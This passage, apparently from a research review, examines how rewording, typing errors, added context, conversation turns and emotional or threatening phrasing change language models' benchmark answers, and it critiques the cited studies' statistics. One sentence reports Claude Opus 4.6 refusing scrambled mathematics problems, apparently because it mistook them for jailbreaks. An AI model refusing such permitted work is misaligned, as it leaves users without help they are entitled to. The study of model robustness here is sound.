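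A model that rarely changes its answers can also have a high brittleness score. If a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and answers the other two correctly under half of the wordings, its accuracy is 99% and its total variance is 0.0099, of which 0.005 is within items. Its brittleness score is therefore 51%, higher than in the example above, where half of the items flipped. This may be why Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar brittleness scores although one loses 4.23 points on average and the other 11.45.

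The score depends on which alterations the researchers choose, since harsher ones would raise it. It is useful for comparing models on the same alterations, but it does not measure a fixed property of a model. It also misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

### The case that scoring is to blame

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. GPT-4o wrote the templates, and the researchers used all of them, so they could not pick ones that suited their argument. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared log-likelihood scoring with scoring by a judge model. With the judge, accuracy barely varied across templates, and this was also true of two older models. The standard deviation fell from 14 percentage points to 2 for Llama 2 7B and from 4 to 1 for an early Mistral model, so the drop came from the scoring and not from progress in the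 models.

The paper's text reports that Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, as scored by the judge, had a range of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Both figures cannot be right, because twelve values with a range of 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least about 0.035, which occurs when the other ten lie exactly halfway between the highest and lowest. The range may be a misprint for 0.017, which is consistent with the paper's tables. The results below come from those tables. The first three columns of numbers are average rank correlations between templates, and the last is the share of questions on which human annotators found one model either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

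| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | n/a | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | n/a | n/a | 0.81 | 88% |

The judge makes rankings much more stable, but part of the reported gain comes from comparing different sets of models. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues could apply rigid scoring only to the four open models, while the judge also scored three commercial ones. Adding models that are clearly stronger or weaker than the rest raises a rank correlation, because their ranks rarely change between templates. On GPQA, the correlation rises from 0.15 with rigid scoring to 0.90 with the judge, but only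 to 0.50 when the judge scores the same four models. At 0.50, the choice of template still often changes which model scores higher.

The human labels are a better test of whether the models are consistent. Three students who did not know the purpose of the study marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one answer per template. The answers for each benchmark came from a single model, either Gemma-2 or GPT-4.1-mini. Hua and colleagues treat the results as evidence of stability because the labels agree much more than would be expected by chance. Yet across all six benchmarks, all the answers to a question received the same mark in only 73% of cases. Each of the remaining 27% of questions had at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

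Annotator errors can explain some of this, because one wrong label among 12 can make a consistent question look inconsistent. If each label had a 1% chance of being wrong, 11% of consistent questions would appear to change. On GPQA, however, about 5% of labels would have to be wrong to make 48% of questions appear to change. An error rate that high is unlikely, because the annotators and the judge model agreed almost perfectly there (Cohen's kappa was 0.98). Most of the changes on GPQA must be real, though some may be chance variation between runs, since the model answered each template only once.

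The templates also differ from the alterations in *Brittlebench*. Hua and colleagues changed the instruction, the option labels and the form of the requested answer but left the text of each question intact. Their results therefore give little evidence of what happens when a user rewords the question or makes typing errors in it.

### Paraphrasing the question

Faghih and colleagues reworded factual and mathematical questions and tested 13 models on them, with no list of answers to choose from. All models ran at temperature zero. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, the newest of the larger commercial models they tested. The last column is the share of questions whose answers did not all get the same label.

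| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points, but the labels changed on a much larger share of questions. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. On the mathematics benchmarks, answers are either right or wrong, so every changed label is a change in correctness. GPT-4.1 was right under some wordings and wrong under others on 15% of the GSM8K problems.

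All 13 models scored lower on average when the GSM8K problems were reworded, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The models may have seen the original problems during training and do better on familiar text. The few faulty paraphrases could also cause much of the drop, because a correct answer to a changed question would be marked wrong under the original answer key. They have less effect on the comparison between models, since every model received the same paraphrases.

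Larger models were usually more consistent. Among six Qwen 3 models, the share of GSM8K problems with mixed labels fell from 47.6% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 16.5% for the largest (32 billion). On SimpleQA, the smallest model had mixed labels on 8.2% of questions, compared with 35.5% for the largest, but it answered none of the questions correctly in their original wording, so it had few chances to switch between right and wrong. Letting the models reason at length improved accuracy and consistency, although many answers still changed.

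Here, as with the human labels from the template study, a model's overall score moved little while a sizeable minority of its individual results changed. Faghih and colleagues graded answers to the factual questions by meaning and treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same, so rigid matching cannot account for most of the changes.

### Typing errors

Zhu and colleagues tested how well models reason when a prompt contains typing errors. They either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("explains" becomes "expkains") or swapped two adjacent letters ("melted" becomes "meltde"). In the main condition, they damaged one character in 10% of the words, which is much milder than the damage in *Brittlebench*. As a control, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know" to prompts without typing errors. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, BoolQ (reading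 comprehension), PIQA and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) and GSM8K.

| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

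Keyboard errors and swapped letters both reduced accuracy in every model, while the fillers made almost no difference to the four open models tested with them. As the share of words with errors rose from 5% to 30%, the open models' accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.9% to 19.1% with keyboard errors and from 54.9% to 11.2% with swapped letters.

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on than with reasoning off. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. They tested each commercial model on only 100 questions per benchmark and gave no confidence intervals. With keyboard errors, the two settings differed by 5.7 points over 400 questions. That is about two standard errors if the answers are independent, so the finding needs a larger test. The finding also conflicts with *Brittlebench*, where reasoning slightly reduced the loss in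 Claude Opus 4.5.

Some of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K comes from typing errors that change the question, rather than from inconsistency. If a swap turns "15 apples" into "51 apples", the old answer is no longer correct, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. Among swapped-letter problems that the models had solved in their clean form, Zhu and colleagues found that 77% of the answers became wrong if an error had hit a number, compared with 33% if it had not.

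A second experiment shows that the location of typing errors matters. Zhu and colleagues used GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K that adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem. They swapped letters either in text the model needed or in an irrelevant passage of equal length. Errors in the relevant text reduced accuracy by 21 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 28). Errors in the irrelevant text reduced it by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2), so the four models showed no reliable change. This result is also evidence against faulty answer extraction as an explanation. If typing errors merely led the models to write their answers in an unexpected form, errors in the irrelevant text should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

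The evidence that broken tokens cause the loss is good but incomplete. Across 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly, the degree of fragmentation was the best single predictor of failure. Prompt length did not explain the effect. On GSM8K, however, keyboard errors and swapped letters broke up the tokens equally, but accuracy was 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swapped letters, compared with 69.4% on clean prompts. In another test, errors that imitate a bad scan of printed text broke up even more tokens but did little harm. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fragments must also be unfamiliar to the model to cause the loss.

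They then ran models on damaged problems, replacing some internal values with those from the clean version. Restoring only the attention pattern made accuracy significantly worse in three of four models, because attention then went to the right positions, but the words there were still damaged. Restoring both attention and token content recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. The result for the fourth, Qwen3.5-9B, was too uncertain to interpret. Each test used only 100 problems.

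Correcting typing errors before the model answers does not reliably help. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B lost on BoolQ when the errors were wrong keys, but it lowered accuracy further when letters were in the wrong order, because it often chose a different real word. Nor can a spell-checker correct 15 mistyped as 51, since both are valid numbers. Asking the model to rewrite the prompt first reduced its accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, because it changed facts in the passage that the question depended on.

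### Medical questions

Small differences in wording could do more harm in medicine than in a quiz, but the evidence for medical questions is more limited. Alkaeed tested general models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and several specialized medical models on MedMCQA, a set of medical examination questions. He replaced medical terms with synonyms and rearranged sentences. In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. A model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from both the original description and the version with synonyms, but chose pulmonary edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, when the sentences were reordered.

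Alkaeed concludes that medical models tolerate new words better than new sentence structures, but the study's models are old and its method for finding synonyms does not always preserve meaning. One example replaces "auscultation", listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. An error after such a change might come from the question rather than the model. The paraphrase tests in PSF-Med are stronger evidence that wording affects medical answers.

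### Rewording the instructions to a judge model

Judge models solve the problem of rigid matching, but they also need instructions, and the wording of those can vary. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as judges on 12 datasets, using an original instruction and four paraphrases for each task, with a temperature just above zero. One instruction read "Is the response understandable?", while another had the judge decide whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend".

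They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. Repeating the same instruction five times gave 0.89. Rewording it reduced the average to 0.40 according to the paper's results table, though the text gives 0.24. Repeating an identical instruction at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output more random, gave 0.39. Going by the table, rewording a judge's instructions reduces agreement about as much as this added randomness does.

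The effect depended on the task. Judges were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from a given document, with an average kappa of 0.69. They were much less consistent when scoring open-ended answers from 1 to 10, with a kappa of 0.28. Part of that difference comes from the measure, since Fleiss' kappa treats a change from 7 to 8 as a complete disagreement, just like a change from 1 to 10. But the length of the scale doesn't explain all of it, because agreement was also low on yes-or-no questions about dialogue, with averages between 0.26 and 0.39.

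The paraphrases were not perfectly equivalent, as human reviewers gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for describing the same task. Subasic and colleagues therefore asked ten people to rate answers using the same sets of instructions, and their agreement was 0.80. The differences in wording that strongly affected the models had much less effect on people.

This finding does not overturn Hua and colleagues' judge-based results. They used the same judge instruction for every template within a benchmark, the judge only had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one, and its verdicts agreed closely with the human labels. But the finding does mean that a study can create a new source of inconsistency if it uses a judge for a more subjective question and reports the result from a single instruction.

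### Which part of the dispute is settled

Hua and colleagues are right about average scores on multiple-choice tests, where changing only the scoring method removed most of the spread between prompt templates in both older and newer models. A large swing in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model is sensitive to changes in the prompt, unless the researchers also checked how the scoring software read the answers. This applies to the largest drops in *Brittlebench*, especially those from padding, and to early reports that relied on similar scoring.

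Their broader claim that sensitivity to wording is mainly a flaw of evaluation does not hold for individual answers. Their own annotators found that answers switched between right and wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, and the paraphrase results for GPT-4.1 show the same pattern without multiple-choice options. Typing errors reduce performance further. Scoring does not explain this loss, because the same errors are nearly harmless in text the model does not need.

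The size of the effect in current models remains uncertain. *Brittlebench* ran each wording once, and the template study collected one answer per template, so their results don't show how many of the changed answers would have changed anyway if the researchers had repeated the same prompt. A study that ran every wording several times could settle this.

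## Long prompts, irrelevant details and many instructions

A user can make a prompt more complicated without changing its central question, for example by pasting in a long email thread, adding a list of rules or explaining what she wants over several messages. These changes can affect the answer in different ways, so each needs its own comparison.

| What is added | How it could change the answer | Comparison that isolates it |
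|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material | The model treats a stray fact or number as part of the problem | Neutral filler of the same length |
| Length | Attention spreads over more text | The same question with different amounts of neutral filler |
| More instructions | The model has more chances to miss one, and some may conflict | Each instruction alone, with filler in place of the others |
| More turns | The model answers too early and builds on its own guess | The same pieces of information in a single prompt |

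A lower score after such a change isn't always a sign of inconsistency, because some additions make the task harder and even a very consistent model would then make more mistakes.

### Irrelevant text

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant details to a problem could mislead the models of the time. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues found the same in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which used altered versions of school mathematics problems. Newer models vary widely in how well they ignore irrelevant text. Other early tests changed the numbers in a problem. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) that a wrong answer on such a test could come from poor reasoning or simply from harder arithmetic.

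Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models questions about two independent causes of one effect, just as rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn. Each question asked for a probability, such as the chance that it rained if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on. In four of the eight conditions, the prompt also contained irrelevant text, either placeholder Latin or sentences from an unrelated story.

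The questions have no single correct answer, because the prompts do not state how common or how strong the causes are. The researchers instead measured how well each model's answers fitted together. They used a causal model in which the probability of the effect is:

P = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths of the causes are m₁ and m₂, and b is the probability of the effect when neither cause is present. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the effect is 82% likely with one cause and 96% likely with both. The researchers fitted the causal model to answers on ten types of question and used it to predict answers on the eleventh.

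Irrelevant text made the answers fit less well, especially when random strings had replaced the names of the causes and effects. In many models, it also weakened explaining away, the inference that if the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored this effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost identically in all eight conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much more consistent when it reasoned first.

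The added text also made the prompts longer, and the main results combine the Latin with the meaningful sentences. The experiment therefore does not show whether the shifts came from distraction or length.

### Scrambled problems and crowded prompts

Golikov and colleagues applied 13 reversible changes to problems from two years of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. Three of them alternate lines, words or characters of the problem with those of an irrelevant one. The others insert double negatives, replace words according to a key, reverse parts of the text or write it in a grid. The prompt explained how to undo every change except the double negatives.

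GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The accuracy of two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as a jailbreak, but they did not test this.

These losses reflect the difficulty of decoding the text as well as solving the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the extra failures came from reading the grid. Golikov and colleagues say a person with pen and paper could decode the text easily, but a language model reads tokens rather than letters, so decoding is a substantial extra task.

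To remove this extra task, the researchers put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models (7 to 120 billion parameters) were less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models' accuracy was steadier, but the researchers tested them only with one and four problems per prompt.

Golikov and colleagues also measured attention in some of the open models as they solved the fourth problem. The attention weights at each step add up to 1, so any weight on the earlier problems leaves less for the current one. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of the weight went to the earlier problems and the model's solutions to them. The researchers conclude that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning, but they did not block this attention to see whether accuracy recovered. Answers that reached the token limit also counted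 as failures, which puts longer tasks at a disadvantage. Putting an equal amount of neutral text before the last problem would show whether length alone has the same effect.

### Changed programs

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) uses CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model must state what a short Python function returns for a given input. The researchers either gave the function ten new inputs or kept the input and changed the code. The code changes included renaming variables, swapping parts of the program, turning one kind of loop into another and inserting lines that never run.

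| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | Renamed variables | Programs right on every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

A new input usually has a new correct answer, so the second column measures how well a model's skill carries over to new problems. The two kinds of code change leave the answer the same, so GPT-5.2's loss of about 23 points on them does show inconsistency. Only the inserted lines are irrelevant material, though, and the results don't report them separately from the other rewrites.

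In the same study, the researchers counted how many decisions each program made as it ran, such as whether to repeat a loop. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. The longer runs are a harder task because a model has to track more steps, so it is likely to make more mistakes even if it never changes its answer.

### Many instructions

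As a prompt gains instructions, the share of answers that follow all of them falls, even if the model follows each one as reliably as before. If a model has a 98% chance of following each instruction, independently of the others, its chance of following all of them is 67% for 20 instructions (0.98²⁰) and 36% for 50. A study that reports only the share of fully compliant answers therefore cannot show whether extra instructions make the model less reliable on each one.

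Failures on different instructions are unlikely to be independent. If a model follows each of 20 instructions 98% of the time, 98% of its answers comply fully when all the failures fall in the same answers, but only 60% do when no answer breaks more than one instruction. Instructions can also conflict, as when a user asks for fewer than 50 words and a full explanation of every step, so adding one can lower the success rate of the others.

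An added instruction can also change answers that it should not affect. With the original CRUXEval prompt, which does not mention that a program might crash, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 14.8% of crashes. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about crashes, it predicted 80.6%. They also tested a prompt that mentioned crashes and told the model to analyse data types. On the original problems, none of which crash, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, while the scores of GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro stayed about the same. GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted a crash in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. The researchers could not explain the rest of the loss.

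GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the published problems with the published instructions, and between 75% and 80% after each of four changes. It may have learned the published answers during training, in which case its original score overstated its skill. Spiess and colleagues did not test this. They used each commercial model's default settings, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering. That could help explain why the smaller GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2 on the changed problems.

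### Tasks spread over several turns

People often leave out details at first and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects models by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. One problem is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then reveals the other facts one message at a time.

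The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries, mathematics and summaries, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition. As a control, they listed all the pieces in a single prompt. The table shows six models' scores in both conditions as a percentage of their score on the original instruction, averaged across tasks.

| Model | All pieces in one prompt | Pieces spread over several turns |
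|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.1% | 64.5% |
| o3 | 98.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 62.5% |

Across all 15 models, the averages were 95.1% when the instructions were reworded as a list and 61% in the multi-turn condition. The rewording therefore explains little of the loss. The multi-turn condition even had an advantage, because a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

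Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete answer before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. In a second experiment, which supports this explanation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on four of the tasks with all the information in one prompt and 59.1% with it spread over several turns. When the user repeated all the information in a final message, the score rose only to 76.6%. The remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier turns, but their length alone may explain some or all of it, because the experiment did not include neutral filler of the same length.

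The researchers conclude that models become much less reliable in conversation but only slightly less able. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled.

The aptitude and unreliability measures do not fully separate ability from reliability. In four of the six tasks, each answer scores either 0 or 100. If a model succeeds in all ten runs of an instruction, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it succeeds in only six, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. A harder task could also cause this drop in successes.

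Lowering the temperature did little to help when instructions were spread over several turns. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with split instructions and a simulated user whose wording still varied. Unreliability stayed at around 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, just as an early token can change the rest of a single answer.

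The models in this study are more than a year old, and later work suggests the loss is avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search documents for their answers. Some did worse as soon as the question was reworded as a series of clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to wait for missing details, which raised its accuracy on the split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. However, each new message in these tests only adds information, while real users also change their minds or correct themselves.

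### Agents given bad information partway through

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 dependent steps. They tested eight models on an ordinary version of each task and on versions that introduced one of 13 kinds of change at some point. An answer counted as correct only if the final result and the method were both right. Claude Opus 5 and human annotators both had to accept it. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the changes.

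| Change | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different term for the same thing | 6.5 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Conflicting sources | 4.4 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| A contradiction of an earlier result | 57.0 | 42.8 | 52.3 | 51.4 |
| An unsupported causal claim | 67.7 | 61.3 | 69.5 | 66.7 |

Only some of the 13 changes preserve the meaning of the task. Using a different term, such as "vitamin C" for "ascorbic acid", lowered the models' scores by 5.2 points on average, and converting a quantity to equivalent units lowered them by 5.5. False or missing information caused much larger drops. Removing a necessary condition lowered scores by 21.5 points, and altering the data lowered them by 44.5.

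These larger losses show that the agents failed to notice a problem, which is different from being inconsistent. In one example, an agent correctly calculated part of a measurement error as 10π/3 cubic centimetres. The next message said that a worksheet recorded the value as 20π/3 and told the agent to use it. The agent used it and got the final answer wrong. A careful scientist would have questioned the worksheet, but the agent was following an explicit instruction.

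The most accurate model on the ordinary tasks was not always the most accurate when the tasks were altered. On the tasks used to test false premises, GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% without the premise and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1%. With the premise, GPT-5.6 fell to 65.4% and Claude Opus 5 to 72.2%. Claude Opus 5 was also the judge model, but it did not know which model it was grading, and human annotators had to agree with its verdicts.

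Errors often took time to appear. When the change was a false citation, 74% of the resulting failures appeared at least two steps later, because the agent did not use the information until then. Agents recovered from 17.1% of the failures that spread to later steps before the task ended. They usually continued as if nothing was wrong. Altered data reduced accuracy by 44.5 points but reduced the share of steps that moved the task forward by only 2.1 points.

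## Emotional wording around factual questions

A user can add a plea, a threat or an insult to a factual question without changing the correct answer. Early research suggested that emotional wording made language models more accurate. Later tests mostly found small average effects that differ in direction between models, and few of these tests separate the effect of emotion from the effect of adding any sentence.

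### EmotionPrompt

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. The method adds one of 11 sentences to the end of a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career" or "Take pride in your work and give it your best". A few of the sentences have little to do with emotion, such as one that asks for a confidence score. The researchers tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported relative gains of 8% on 24 tasks from a collection called Instruction Induction and 115% on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

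Both figures match the results for the best-scoring sentence, which the researchers picked for each model after seeing the scores. The table shows four of the six comparisons, averaged over the models. On BIG-Bench, guessing scores 0 and human experts score 100.

| Test | Original prompt | Average of 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
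| Instruction Induction, with solved examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The 115% is the average of a 17% gain with human-written prompts and a 213% gain with machine-written ones, which started close to guessing. In the first row, the sentences added only 0.33 points on average, and three of the six models, including GPT-4, became less accurate. The best of 11 scores will usually look good even if the sentences have no effect. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 3.2 points above the average, which is close to the 3.3-point gap in the first row.

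Li and colleagues also reported that the sentences made answers more truthful on TruthfulQA. For Vicuna, an open model, the average share of truthful answers rose from 77% to 82%, but the share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%. The benchmark counts a refusal to answer as truthful, so Vicuna may simply have become more evasive.

### Threats and tips

After a social media post claimed that offering a model a tip improves its answers, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with phrases ranging from a refusal to tip to an offer of $1,000.

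*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of eight prompt additions, including the career sentence from EmotionPrompt, threats to punch the model or kick a puppy, and the offer of a trillion-dollar tip. The researchers ran five models 25 times on each of 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They found no meaningful effect overall, although 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were significant on GPQA and 10 of 40 on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two in 40 at the usual 5% threshold.

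Some of the significant results have explanations other than emotion. Two Gemini models did much worse when the prompt included an email threatening a shutdown, because they responded to the email instead of the question. The most notable gain, close to 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, came from a story about a mother who needs cancer treatment. The story also told the model that it was an expert and should complete the task fully, and those instructions could have helped on their own.

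### Politeness and rudeness

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly when the wording was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two questions. When they repeated the test for a longer paper, also titled *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), the figures were 82.6% and 82.2%.

The longer paper, from May 2026, also tested seven tones, from flattery to threats, on 570 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Two months later, in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) tested the same four models on the same questions, with new sentences to set the tone. Both studies used ten runs per tone. The table compares their results in percentage points.

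| Model | Range across tones, May | Range across tones, July | Threat minus neutral, May | Threat minus neutral, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2.1 | 1.2 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 11.1 | 0.8 | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 2.5 | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 3.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect of a threat changed direction between the May and July studies in three of the four models. The neutral prompts had no added sentence in May, but in July they had one about as long as those in the other conditions. The July prompts also included an instruction to reason step by step and a differently worded threat. It is unclear which of these changes mattered, but the reversals show that an effect of tone measured in one set-up may not carry over to another, even for the same model and questions.

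Tone seemed to affect the length of the answers much more than their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's average answer was 44% shorter with the neutral sentence than with the polite one. But the neutral sentence also contained a request for a single letter, and the rude one contained an instruction not to "give any extra text". A polite request for brevity might have had the same effect.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three other models on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using very polite, very rude and plain wording. Rudeness significantly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but most effects lost significance when the researchers combined the subjects. They made 54 comparisons with ordinary 95% confidence intervals, so two or three would probably appear significant by chance.

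### Six emotions on six benchmarks

In April 2026, Zhao, Yang and colleagues at Harvard published a broader test, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* They had GPT-4o write a short sentence to put before each question, expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. One angry example is "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature zero on six benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension, everyday reasoning, social situations and a mixture of hard reasoning tasks.

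Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The paper gives exact figures for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, on which the researchers also tested a fourth model, GPT-OSS. The ranges below cover the six emotions.

| Model | No added sentence | Emotional sentence first | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.0% | 94.6–95.4% | 88.4–93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 94.6–95.1% | 87.2–93.3% |
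| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 93.7–94.2% | 86.7–92.7% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 92.9–94.9% | 87.0–92.2% |

In the three main models, no emotional sentence changed accuracy by more than half a point. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the problem also made little difference. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. All four models lost the most accuracy on the "surprise" paraphrases, which suggests that some of those paraphrases may have changed the problem.

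Results varied more on SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions, though Zhao and colleagues present them only as a chart. The same emotion could improve one model's results and worsen another's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context interacts with reasoning about people. If a question asks how someone will feel after an argument, a model could take "I feel like crying over this mess" as part of the story. Alternatively, social questions may have less clear-cut answers, so any added sentence would change more of the models' responses.

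The researchers then varied the strength of the emotion on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using sentences such as "I am happy", "I am very happy" and "I am extremely happy". Accuracy stayed close to the baseline at all three levels, with a slight downward trend overall and no consistent pattern across models and emotions. Adding an adverb changes the intensity only mildly, so these results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a long, furious message.

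Four graduate students also wrote emotional sentences for 250 MedQA questions, of which 219 had usable answer keys. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's, and neither source was consistently better. But with only 219 questions, the test could miss a difference of several points. If the two sources led to different outcomes on 10% of the questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points.

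Both kinds of sentence could also give the model information. Before one medical question, GPT-4o's happy sentence and the students' angry one both called the case an "ethical dilemma", which indicated the kind of question that followed.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

Zhao and colleagues argue that emotion can still be useful if a program chooses the right one for each question. Their program, EmotionRL, works as follows:

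1. The researchers run the language model on each training question with all six emotions and record a reward r of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.
2. They convert the six rewards into target weights, so that emotions that led to correct answers get more weight.
3. A small neural network learns to predict these weights from an embedding of the question.
4. For a new question, the network picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the language model answers once.

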